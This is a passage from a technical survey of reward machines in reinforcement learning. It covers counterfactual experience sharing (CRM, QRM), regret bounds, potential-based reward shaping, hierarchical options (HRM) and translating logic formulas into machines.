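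1. In environment state s and machine state u, choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q(s, u, a) and occasionally a random one.
2. Take the action, observe s′ and compute the label.
3. Build the set of experiences, one per non-terminal machine state.
4. Apply the ordinary Q-learning update to each of them. With DQN or DDPG, put them all in the replay buffer instead.
5. Continue from s′ and the real next machine state.

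In tabular Q-learning, updating every machine state from each step adds two lines of code to the cross-product baseline. CRM and QRM are the same algorithm in this setting, because a single table of Q(s, u, a) holds the same entries as the separate tables Qᵤ(s, a), and both algorithms update each entry in the same way.

QRM and CRM differ when they use neural networks. QRM trains a small network for each machine state. CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input, so an update for one machine state also changes the estimates for the others. This can help if the machine states require common skills, such as steering, but it can also cause interference. The network must also be large enough to represent the behaviour for every machine state. CRM is much easier to combine with existing code. Toro Icarte and colleagues left QRM out of their continuous-control experiments because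 they did not see how to integrate it with DDPG, whereas CRM only required them to add experiences to the buffer.

This method works for any memory that the learner can simulate. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends it to machines with counters, where a counterfactual experience can start from a different count as well as a different machine state. *About Time* (2025) extends it to timed reward machines, which have clocks and can reward an agent for doing things early, late or slowly. Here the counterfactual experiences use other clock readings and delays. In tabular Q-learning on two small gridworld tasks, Taxi and Frozen Lake, they raised returns significantly and shortened the episodes.

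### Why the methods converge

When values are stored in tables, both methods converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, as the baseline also requires. Where outcomes are random, the learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace. Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof for ordinary Q-learning requires the next state in each update to occur with its true probability.

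Synthetic experiences meet that requirement. In the cross-product, taking action a in (s, ū) leads to (s′, ū′) with probability p(s′ | s, a), because ū′ is certain once s′ is known. The real step produced s′ with the same probability, so each synthetic update is a valid Q-learning update on the cross-product, and the 1992 proof still applies. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same argument for QRM, one machine at a time, and rely on occasional random actions for exploration. Experiences from the same step share one s′, so their errors are correlated, but each Q-value is still updated from a correctly distributed sample.

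The proof fails if the labelling function makes mistakes. If the detector reports "office" in a corridor, the baseline learns a false reward only when the agent is carrying coffee, but CRM records the false reward in u₁ whatever the agent is carrying. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and concede that this assumption is unrealistic for many real problems.

The agent must also observe the full state of the environment. If carrying coffee slowed the robot but the environment state left out whether it had coffee, the outcome of a step would depend on the machine state. The synthetic experiences would then show the robot moving at the wrong speed. A related bias arises when the machine serves as memory for something the agent cannot see.

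Neural networks void the guarantee, as they do for ordinary Q-learning.

### How much data sharing can save

Two theoretical papers examine whether sharing experience reduces the amount of data needed, which convergence in the limit does not show. They use regret, the total reward a learner loses during training compared with an optimal policy. Here, O is the number of environment states, A the number of actions, M the number of machine states, H the length of an episode and T the total number of steps.

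Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the learner knows the machine. An ordinary algorithm on the cross-product cannot guarantee regret below the order of √(HMOAT), where H is the episode length, M the number of machine states, O the number of observations, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. Their algorithm estimates the environment's transition probabilities once for all machine states. The leading term of its regret is of the order of √(HOAT), and M appears only in a logarithmic factor. With nine machine states, this term is a third as large, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Because regret grows with the square root of T, the algorithm then needs a ninth of the data to reach the same average loss per step.

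However, the leading term dominates only when T is at least H³O³A², which is 16 trillion steps for a grid of 100 squares with four actions and episodes of 100 steps. The algorithm also differs from QRM and CRM because it builds a model of the environment. The theorem therefore supports the principle of sharing experience across machine states, but it does not predict the savings in a realistic experiment.

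*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that must estimate the machine's transitions, which may be random. The upper bound on regret grows with MO√A for an ordinary algorithm and with √(M²E + O²A) for the paper's algorithm, where M, O and A are the numbers of machine states, environment states and actions, and E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. With ten machine states, 100 environment states, four actions and E = 3, these factors are 2,000 and about 200. Because these figures come from upper bounds, the difference in actual regret may be smaller.

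### Why PPO cannot use the synthetic data directly

Q-learning, DQN and DDPG are off-policy, so they can use the synthetic experiences. PPO cannot, because it needs actions sampled from its current policy.

Suppose the policy steps from Y into the office 10% of the time without coffee and 90% of the time with it. If CRM relabels steps taken without coffee as steps taken with it, the policy appears in the relabeled data to enter the office 10% of the time with coffee instead of 90%, and PPO would compute its improvement from the wrong averages.

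Importance sampling can correct the proportions by weighting each experience with the ratio of the two probabilities. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) derives this correction for agents that pursue different goals. In the example, the weight is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The ratios multiply along a trajectory, so ten such steps would get a weight of about 3.5 billion, and a few trajectories would outweigh all the others.

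Other researchers have combined off-policy data with policy gradients. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) generates counterfactual trajectories from an automaton that tracks a temporal logic formula, and reports gains with both policy gradients and Q-learning. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) trains an off-policy learner alongside PPO on the same stream of experience and adds a term to PPO's objective that pulls its policy towards the off-policy learner's choices. This combination had the best final success rate in the paper's tests on Craftax, a survival game with up to 512 goals. The agents have goals instead of a reward machine, but the obstacle is the same, because a policy acts differently for each goal.

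### Comparison with hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces HER, a robotics method similar to CRM. HER trains agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as a target position for a box. When an episode fails, HER stores it a second time with the box's final position as the target. As with CRM, this is justified because the goal affects the agent's choices but not the dynamics.

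The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) uses a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the row matches a random target. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so an agent that explores at random will practically never reach the target. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 bits, and DQN with HER solved it for up to 50.

The idea of learning about every goal from every step, which CRM applies to the stages of a task, is older than both methods. Matthews and colleagues trace it to work by Kaelbling in 1993, which used tables, and to Horde, a 2011 system that learned many value functions in parallel.

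HER relabels experience by swapping one goal state for another, so it cannot express tasks such as "reach this ball without touching the others" or "keep going back and forth", which are easy to write as machines for CRM. But an agent trained with HER can often reach goals it has never practised, and Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to get similar generalisation to new machines. HER also produces a success from every failed episode, because the agent always ends up somewhere, whereas CRM produces one only if the agent happens to do something that another stage rewards.

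*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines CRM with HER. Its method copies each trajectory once per machine state, as CRM does, then relabels each copy with the environment state and machine state in which it ended. On four simulated parking tasks, with DDPG and 20 runs per method, CRM continued to work well as the automaton grew but added little when the goal was hard to find, which was where HER helped most. On the hardest task, only the combination learned a successful policy.

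### Experiments in three small worlds

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in three environments in 2018 and used the same three for CRM in 2020.

| Environment | Tasks | Runs in 2018 | Runs in 2020 | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 | 30 | 60 | tabular Q-learning |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | 3 on each of 10 maps | 6 on each of 10 maps | tabular Q-learning |
| Water world | 10 | 10 maps | 2 on each of 10 maps | Double DQN |

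The office tasks are to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four points, always without breaking a decoration. In the Minecraft-like grid, the agent gathers wood, iron and grass to make objects. To get a gem, for instance, it must get wood, use a workbench, get iron, use a toolshed and use the resulting axe, though it can get the iron at any time before using the toolshed.

Water world is a box of coloured balls that drift and bounce off the walls. The agent is also a ball, and it accelerates in one of four directions. Positions and velocities are real numbers, so the learner needs a neural network, in this case double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. Some tasks are loose sequences, such as red and then green. In strict tasks, the agent must touch red, green and blue in that order, and it fails if it touches anything else. An agent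 that touches blue first has failed, but CRM also records that step as a success in the machine state where only blue remains.

The 2018 experiments compared QRM with Q-learning on the cross-product and two hierarchical learners, which train a sub-policy for each event and a second policy to choose among them. One hierarchical learner also used the reward machine to rule out pointless sub-policies. QRM learned optimal policies for all four office tasks. The hierarchical learners settled on worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training at 50,000 steps. QRM also outperformed the other methods in the Minecraft-like grid over a million steps, and its neural network version did so in water world over two million.

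The 2018 experiments scored agents by discounted reward as a fraction of the best possible, which exaggerated small differences. If the best route takes 100 steps and an agent takes 104, that score is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, although the agent is only 4% slower. The 2020 experiments instead used average reward per step, which gives 0.96 in the same case. Part of QRM's 2018 lead over the hierarchical learners may therefore come from the measure. Its lead over plain Q-learning is harder to explain that way, since it also appeared under the new measure.

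In all the 2018 experiments, the agent also learned several tasks together, which gave some readers the impression that the method needed more than one. In 2020 Toro Icarte and colleagues added single-task experiments. They also compared CRM with HRM, a hierarchical method that learns a sub-policy for each edge of the machine, and tried adding reward shaping, which derives intermediate rewards from the machine.

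In the office, CRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks and far outperformed the baseline. When the only task was the hardest one, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did best, but by a smaller margin. That makes sense, because an agent with four tasks can share each step among more machine states. The margin over the baseline was much larger in the Minecraft-like grid, where rewards are rarer and Q-learning alone made almost no progress.

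HRM usually learned faster than CRM at first but then settled on a worse policy. In the two grids, shaping helped CRM and plain Q-learning but made HRM worse. In the water-world runs with ten tasks, shaping made every method worse. CRM found the best policies in water world, both on ten tasks and on one.

The water-world runs also compared CRM with QRM, and the two performed about equally well. QRM used networks with six layers of 64 units, while CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units to perform comparably. CRM's network therefore had about 2.1 million weights between its hidden layers, compared with about 20,000 in each QRM network. But QRM uses a separate network for each non-terminal machine state. Written out directly, the ten tasks have 77 such states in total, and 77 networks would have about 1.6 million of these weights, which is similar to CRM's total.

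These results are good evidence that sharing experience works when, as in all three worlds, the machine is correct, the events are easy to detect and the agent often triggers them by chance. The learning curves are plotted against environment steps, which favours methods that do more computing per step.

### What it costs to compute

The average running times in Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2020 experiments, without shaping, were:

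| Environment | Setting | Baseline | CRM | HRM | CRM relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (seconds) | one task | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 4.8 |
| Office (seconds) | four tasks | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Minecraft-like (minutes) | one task | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7 |
| Minecraft-like (minutes) | ten tasks | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 | 38 |
| Water world (hours) | one task | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
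| Water world (hours) | ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 | 7.5 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | first task | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | second task | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The grid experiments ran on a single processor core, which performs the extra updates one after another. Water world and HalfCheetah ran on a graphics card, which processes many experiences in parallel. In water world, CRM trained on 32 experiences per machine state at each update, while the baseline trained on 32 in total. The single strict-sequence task has three non-terminal states, so CRM trained on 96 experiences per update and took about 10% longer. With ten tasks, each update used about 2,500 experiences, which was more than the card could process in parallel.

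Twenty extra hours on a graphics card may be worthwhile for a physical robot, where steps are slow and wear out the hardware. In a fast simulator, the baseline could use the same hours to collect far more experience, though that does not help if it never finds a reward.

A network with one set of outputs per machine state could reduce the computation needed to update every state. Matthews and colleagues used a similar layout for 512 goals, where naive relabelling multiplied the data by 512. Their network takes only the environment state as input and outputs the values for all goals at once. Learning about every goal this way was only 34% slower than learning about one, and 264 times faster than naive relabelling. However, the network must represent every goal at once, and on some easy goals it did worse than a network that receives the goal as an input. With continuous actions, the policy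 update still needs a separate pass for each goal.

### When sharing adds nothing

CRM helps when an agent in one machine state happens to take a step that another machine state would reward. For example, an agent looking for coffee will sometimes walk into the office, and a robot heading for B may slip back to A. CRM learns from these rewards, which the baseline misses.

In a corridor with points B, C, D, E and F in a row, a machine might advance one stage at each point and give its only reward at F. The agent has to pass the other four points to reach F, so the machine is already in its last stage when the agent arrives. Until the agent first reaches F, no step would have earned a reward in any stage, so every synthetic experience has zero reward. CRM then multiplies the data without making rewards any less rare. Toro Icarte and colleagues' second HalfCheetah task follows this pattern,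 and CRM was unreliable on it. In such a task, the agent needs some signal for reaching B, C, D and E.

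## 2018 to 2020: intermediate rewards and sub-policies derived from the machine

The machine's stages already mark the points on the way to a distant reward, such as B, C, D and E in the corridor. Two methods turn these stages into a learning signal. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards computed from the machine and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains a separate sub-policy for each move between stages. HRM gives a stronger signal than reward shaping, but the agent can end up with a worse policy.

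### Rewards that cancel out

A plain bonus for reaching a stage can change which policy is best, as with the robot that rocks back and forth across the edge of A. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes early experiments in which agents kept returning to regions that gave a bonus and carried no penalty for leaving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. They proved that this bonus never changes the optimal policies and that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other added reward might change them.

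With a reward machine, Φ can depend on the machine state alone. Write rₜ for the original reward at step t and Φₜ for the potential of the machine state at that time. Over an episode of N steps, the shaped return is

Σ γᵗ [ rₜ + γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ ] = G + γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

where t runs from 0 to N − 1 and G is the original return. The sum telescopes: step 0 contributes +γΦ₁ and step 1 contributes −γΦ₁, and every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. Φ₀ is the same for every policy, because it depends only on where the agent starts. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ_N shrinks to zero.

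In a task that ends, γᴺΦ_N can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions determine the final state. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, entering the first gives 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent learns to choose the first. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero prevents this. Grześ applies the same rule to the last state of an episode that a time limit cuts off.

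### Solving the machine as a small decision problem

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine itself as a decision problem whose states are the machine states and whose actions are the labels, as if the agent could simply choose which event happens next. Value iteration solves it. Every v(u) starts at zero, and the algorithm repeats the update

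v(u) ← max over labels σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes. In the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives v(u₁) = 1, the reward for delivery. The second gives v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third changes nothing, and the end states keep the value 0.

The method uses no information from the environment, so it requires a simple reward machine, one that outputs plain numbers. It therefore does not apply to the HalfCheetah machine, whose reward includes a penalty on the torques. A designer could still write potentials for that machine by hand, since the telescoping argument holds for any Φ.

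Camacho and colleagues set Φ(u) = −v(u) rather than the more obvious Φ(u) = v(u), and Toro Icarte and colleagues kept the minus sign in 2020. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite sign. It sets Φ(u) = γ^dist(u), where dist(u) is the smallest number of transitions from u to the goal. For the coffee machine this gives 0.81 in u₀, 0.9 in u₁ and 1 at the goal. The end state for a broken decoration has no route to the goal, so its potential is 0. The goal's potential replaces the separate reward of 1 for delivery.

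The two conventions give these total rewards:

| Machine state | Event | Negated values | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | nothing (waiting) | −0.81 + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| u₀ | coffee | −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| u₁ | nothing (waiting) | −0.9 + 1 = 0.1 | 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| u₁ | office | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
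| u₁ | decoration | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

In the distance-to-goal column, steps that make progress get a reward of zero and all others get a negative reward. An agent that delivers at step N gets a return of 0.9ᴺ − 0.81, and one that never delivers gets −0.81. The original returns were 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ and 0. Multiplying the original returns by 0.9 and subtracting 0.81 gives the shaped returns, so both rank all policies in the same order.

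The nonzero potential at the goal does no harm here, although it seems to break the rule about terminal states, because it replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020), kept the reward of 1 and required only that all goal states share one constant potential c. That condition is slightly too weak, because with c = −2 and γ = 0.9, reaching the goal would give 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 before subtracting the potential of the previous state, and the agent would do better never to finish. The published version drops the separate reward and requires the goal potential to be positive.

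The reward machine for stacking two blocks has an edge that leads backwards, unlike the coffee machine. With γ = 0.7, the potential is 0.49 when both blocks are on the table, 0.7 when the gripper holds one, and 1 when they are stacked. Putting the held block back on the table gives a reward of 0.343 − 0.7 = −0.357, while wasting an action while holding it gives −0.21. If one action is always enough to make any transition in the machine, as in block stacking, the best Q-value is zero in every state. Camacho and colleagues argue that this makes large networks train more stably. In the coffee grid, reaching the coffee takes many steps, so the best Q-values are mostly negative.

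### A reward for breaking decorations

Under the negated convention, the agent gets 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards, because the end state's potential of 0 is higher than the earlier potentials of −0.9 and −1. Any ending therefore earns a positive shaping reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a designer can't fix this by giving bad endings a lower potential, because the guarantee requires the same potential at every terminal state.

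Shaping still preserves the optimal policy. Waiting forever in u₀ earns 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which equals the reward for breaking a decoration. Both were worth 0 in the original task, so shaping has raised both by 0.9. A delivery is worth more than either, however late it is.

The shaped rewards give no overall incentive to collect coffee, although Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 per step as one. The step that collects the coffee earns 0, so an agent that takes it at once and then waits forever gets 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, the same as an agent that never takes it. Shaping can't make any behaviour more worthwhile overall, and only affects what the agent tries while its estimates are still wrong.

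At that stage, decorations can mislead the agent. If all Q-values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, breaking a decoration raises the value of that action to 0.45, while an ordinary step raises its value to only 0.045. The agent will then seek out decorations until it learns not to. If the values start at 2, as they did in the 2020 grid experiments, the same updates lower the value of breaking a decoration to 1.45 and that of an ordinary step to 1.945, so the agent avoids decorations from the start.

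### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) explains why the starting values matter so much. Given the same experience, a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. The two also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do in the usual exploration rules.

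In the coffee task, negated shaping with starting values of 2 amounts to ordinary Q-learning with starting values of 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. Because no true value in this task exceeds 1, these starting values are still optimistic and drive the learner to try everything, but they need far less correction than starting values of 2 would. This may largely explain why shaping helped in the grids.

A neural network's outputs usually start near zero. Negated shaping then resembles starting with values of −0.9 and −1.0, below every true value. Wiewiora warns that a learner with such pessimistic initial values may take time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal, whereas optimistic values keep the time polynomial in deterministic environments. This would fit the results in water world, the one test with neural networks, where Camacho and colleagues found in 2019 that shaping added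 nothing and Toro Icarte and colleagues later found that it did harm. But nobody has isolated the cause, and the equivalence between shaping and initial values is exact only for tables. Shaping with the distance-to-goal potential helped deep networks on the simulated pick-and-place tasks, but those experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to the sign of the potential.

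Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how sensitive learning is to the starting values. They gave a Q-learner on a 25 × 25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of every state. It converged quickly with starting values of 0, but with 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Their remedy is to shift the potential instead of the starting values. Adding b / (γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential adds b to every reward except the last. That exception brings back the problem with endings, because a large shift makes all of them look very good or very bad.

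Another limitation of a potential that depends only on the machine state is that every step within a stage earns the same amount, whichever way the agent moves, so the agent still has to find the coffee by luck. Ng and colleagues also describe distance-based potentials, which a designer could combine with the machine by using, for example, the distance to the coffee in u₀ and to the office in u₁.

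In continuous control, such potentials can penalise slow progress. Suppose the potential is the number of metres covered along a 10-metre track from A to B, with γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.05 seconds. Halfway along, a robot walking towards B at 1 metre per second moves from 5 to 5.05 metres and earns 0.99 × 5.05 − 5 = −0.0005, a slight penalty. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has some version of this flaw. The flaw doesn't change the optimal policy, but it may affect early learning.

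Shaping from the machine remains in use. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies a distance-to-goal potential to agents with unreliable event detectors. Such an agent can't be sure which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each one, and the paper defines the potential over those probabilities.

### One option per edge

With shaping, the agent still learns a single policy for the whole task. HRM, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides the task into options. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. HRM creates one option for every pair of machine states connected by an edge, including edges from a state back to itself. The option u→w may start whenever the machine is in u, and it stops when the machine leaves u or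 the episode ends. The machine state doesn't change while an option runs, so the option's policy needs only the environment state as input.

In the coffee-and-mail machine from the earlier example, let u₀ stand for nothing yet, u₁ for coffee only, u₂ for mail only and u₃ for both. Five edges make progress: u₀→u₁, u₀→u₂, u₁→u₃, u₂→u₃ and u₃→end. Each of the four states also has a self-loop for steps on which nothing relevant happens, which brings the total to nine options.

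Toro Icarte and colleagues dropped the self-loop options in their experiments, because no good policy in those worlds needs to stay in a stage on purpose. They also dropped options that lead to bad endings, such as breaking a decoration. This requires the designer to give failure its own end state. If breaking a decoration and delivering the mail led to the same end state, the option u₃→end would be rewarded for both.

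An option u→w between different states is trained on the machine's ordinary reward plus a term that depends on where the machine goes:

- r⁺, a bonus, if the machine moves from u to w
- r⁻, a penalty, if it moves from u to some other state
- nothing extra if it stays in u

A self-loop option gets only the ordinary reward. The grid experiments used r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0. As printed in the paper, the formula also applies r⁻ to every step that stays in u, which would matter greatly if r⁻ were −1. In the surrounding text, r⁻ applies only when the machine takes the wrong exit. The authors' released code, *rm_environment.py*, applies it only then or when the episode ends before the machine leaves u.

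HRM updates all its options from every step, using the same idea as CRM. Suppose the agent is on its way to fetch coffee, in u₀, and happens to step on the mail square:

| Option | Sub-task | Where the mail takes the machine | Option reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀→u₁ | fetch coffee first | u₂ | r⁻ |
| u₀→u₂ | fetch mail first | u₂ | r⁺ |
| u₁→u₃ | fetch mail, already carrying coffee | u₃ | r⁺ |
| u₂→u₃ | fetch coffee, already carrying mail | stays in u₂ | 0 |
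| u₃→end | deliver both | stays in u₃ | 0 |

Two options have learned something about reaching the mail, although the agent was following neither. Each option has its own Q-function, and its update is

Q_{u→w}(s, a) ← Q_{u→w}(s, a) + α [ r_{u→w} + γ max Q_{u→w}(s′, a′) − Q_{u→w}(s, a) ]

where r_{u→w} is the option reward. The term with the maximum drops out when the option stops.

### Choosing among the options

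A higher-level policy picks the next option each time one stops. It has its own Q-function over the environment state, the machine state and the available options, and it learns from the machine's reward alone, without the bonuses. If an option runs for k steps and collects a discounted reward R, the target for its value is

R + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, w′)

where the maximum is over the options w′ available in the new machine state u′.

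Suppose the agent can finish in 12 steps by fetching coffee first, or in 16 by fetching mail first. The coffee is 3 steps away. Having the coffee with 9 steps left is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the coffee option is worth 0.9³ × 0.43 = 0.31. The mail option is worth 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21. From another part of the building, fetching mail first might be worth more, and the policy can learn that too because the environment state is one of its inputs.

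This structure helps explain why HRM learns quickly at first. Each option gets a reward as soon as the agent reaches its sub-goal, even if the agent never finishes the whole task. Once the options work, the value of a delivery has to spread back through three decisions instead of 12 steps.

In the corridor from B to F, an option gets its bonus at each point, a signal that CRM lacks there. HRM did best on the HalfCheetah version of that task.

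The size of the bonus is another number that has to be set by hand. In the HalfCheetah shuttle task, the bonus, like the lap reward, has to outweigh the penalty on torques. If the run to B takes 100 steps at full effort, the bonus must exceed about 100, so the value of 1 used in the grids would be too small.

### Why HRM can settle on a worse policy

Suppose the office building has two coffee machines. One is 3 steps from the agent but 12 from the office, and the other is 5 steps away and 4 from the office. The second gives the shorter route, at 9 steps in total rather than 15.

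The coffee option gets its bonus on arrival at a coffee machine. With r⁺ = 1, going to the near machine is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and going to the far one is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the option learns to go to the near machine. But the full delivery is worth only 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23 through the near machine, compared with 0.9⁸ = 0.43 through the far one. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it has only one option for fetching coffee. A larger bonus doesn't help either, since it scales both of the option's values equally.

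The error comes from a term missing from the option's update. When QRM updates the step that reaches the coffee, its target includes the value of that square in the next machine state, which is higher at the coffee machine closer to the office. An HRM option ends at the coffee, so its value excludes everything that happens afterward. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the options myopic. On HalfCheetah, an option that has to reach B arrives at full speed and overshoots, because the need to brake afterward doesn't affect its value.

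*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes both methods as learning options, with QRM learning one per machine state and the other method learning one per edge. It attributes the per-edge method's suboptimality to its higher-level policy, which can choose only among options and not individual actions.

HRM does have a weaker guarantee. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) studies a related setting, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. Under standard assumptions, the learned policy is the best of all policies that choose among the given options. It can match the best policy overall only if the options are good enough. This condition is demanding, since the coffee option solves its own sub-task perfectly but still leads to a poor delivery route.

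*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) also uses the abbreviation HRM, but for a set of reward machines that can call one another. An agent can have several options running at once on a stack, and it abandons any that no longer match the path taken through the machines.

### The pattern in the experiments

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2020 experiments, HRM learned faster at first in the grids and water world, but CRM reached a better final policy. The HalfCheetah corridor was the one exception to this pattern. Reaching each point quickly there is close to the best way of reaching the last one, so a myopic option loses very little.

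Shaping helped in the discrete worlds but not in water world, the only continuous one in this comparison. Shaping combines easily with CRM, since each synthetic experience gets the shaping reward for its own machine state.

With HRM, shaping did harm even in the grids. Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why, and found that certain bonuses and starting values could slightly reverse the effect. Part of the cause may be that, in their code, an option's reward includes the shaping reward. In the coffee task, the option for fetching coffee then receives 0.09 for every step without coffee, worth 0.9 in total if it never gets there. Reaching the coffee on the tenth step is worth 0.94. Without shaping, the same two outcomes are worth 0 and 0.39, so the difference between them is ten times as large. With shaping, breaking a decoration also earns the option 0.9. The potentials cancel over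 a whole episode, but an option stops at a machine state whose potential is not zero, so the guarantee for shaping does not cover it.

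## 2019 to 2026: generating machines from logic, plans and natural language

In the examples so far, a person lists the machine's states and edges by hand. This is easy for a coffee delivery, but a machine with dozens of edges is tedious to write and easy to get wrong. Camacho and colleagues, in the same 2019 paper that introduced automatic potentials, proposed that the designer write the task in whichever formal language suits it and that software translate it into a reward machine. Learning methods such as QRM then have to handle only one format.

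### From a formula to a machine

The source languages include regular expressions, LTL, the past-time logic of Bacchus and colleagues, and subsets of Golog (a language for programming agents) and TLA+ (a language for specifying concurrent software). The translation works when the language describes patterns that a finite automaton can recognise. Some of the languages cover fewer of these patterns than others. For example, LTL on finite traces, the version for runs that end, cannot express "visit A an even number of times", although a two-state automaton can check it.

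The designer supplies one or more pairs, each consisting of a number and a formula. The agent receives the number at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. Suppose the number is 1 and the formula is

eventually (coffee and eventually office), and always not decoration

The software first turns the formula into an automaton. One way to do this by hand is to rewrite the formula after each label, as LPOPL does, and create one state for each different remainder. At the start, the remainder is the whole formula (u₀). Once the agent has coffee, the remainder is "eventually office, and always not decoration" (u₁). After the agent reaches the office, only "always not decoration" is left (u₂). Breaking a decoration makes the formula false whatever happens next, which gives a fourth state, "failed".

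| State | What the label contains | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ |
| u₀ | coffee, no office, no decoration | u₁ |
| u₀ | coffee and office, no decoration | u₂ |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | u₂ |
| u₂ | no decoration | u₂ |
| u₀, u₁ or u₂ | decoration | failed |
| failed | anything | failed |

The only accepting state is u₂, because a run that stops there has satisfied the formula. The third row differs from the hand-written coffee machine because "eventually" includes the present step. Reaching a square with both coffee and an office would therefore complete the task at once, while the hand-written machine would move to u₁ and require another office visit. No square in the grid has both, but the example shows that a translator implements the formula as written, even if the designer meant something else.

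The software then attaches the reward of 1 to every transition into an accepting state. With this formula, staying in u₂ is also such a transition, so the agent would earn 1 for the delivery and another 1 at every later step until it broke a decoration. To prevent this, Camacho and colleagues add a clause requiring that, once the agent has had coffee, it is at the office exactly when the run ends. Any step after the delivery now violates the formula, so every edge out of u₂ leads to "failed" and the agent gets its reward only once. Ending the episode at u₂ would have the same effect.

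If the designer supplies several pairs, the machine runs all the automata in parallel. Each machine state combines one state from each automaton, and the reward is the sum of the numbers paired with the automata that have just entered an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives the same rewards as the original pairs. Two four-state automata produce at most 16 machine states, but ten can produce more than a million. Even a single formula can yield an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although tools such as Spot usually work well in practice.

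### Why one plan is not enough

A machine translated from a formula has only the stages the designer put into the formula. In a Minecraft-like world, "eventually a bridge" states the goal completely, but its machine has a single stage before the end. The reward is therefore as sparse as before, and CRM and shaping have no intermediate stages to use. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner to find the missing stages.

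The designer describes the world once, as a list of high-level actions with their conditions and effects. For example, using the factory requires wood and iron, consumes both and produces a bridge. Using the toolshed requires wood and grass, and also produces a bridge. A planner can then work out the steps to any goal in that world.

Illanes and colleagues had already built machines this way in 2019 and 2020, using a single plan for each task. Some plans were sequential, with a fixed order such as wood, iron, factory. Others were partial-order plans, which fix only the order that matters, so the agent could get wood and iron in either order before going to the factory. Agents learned better with the partial-order plans, but even a partial-order plan for an iron bridge rules out building a rope bridge.

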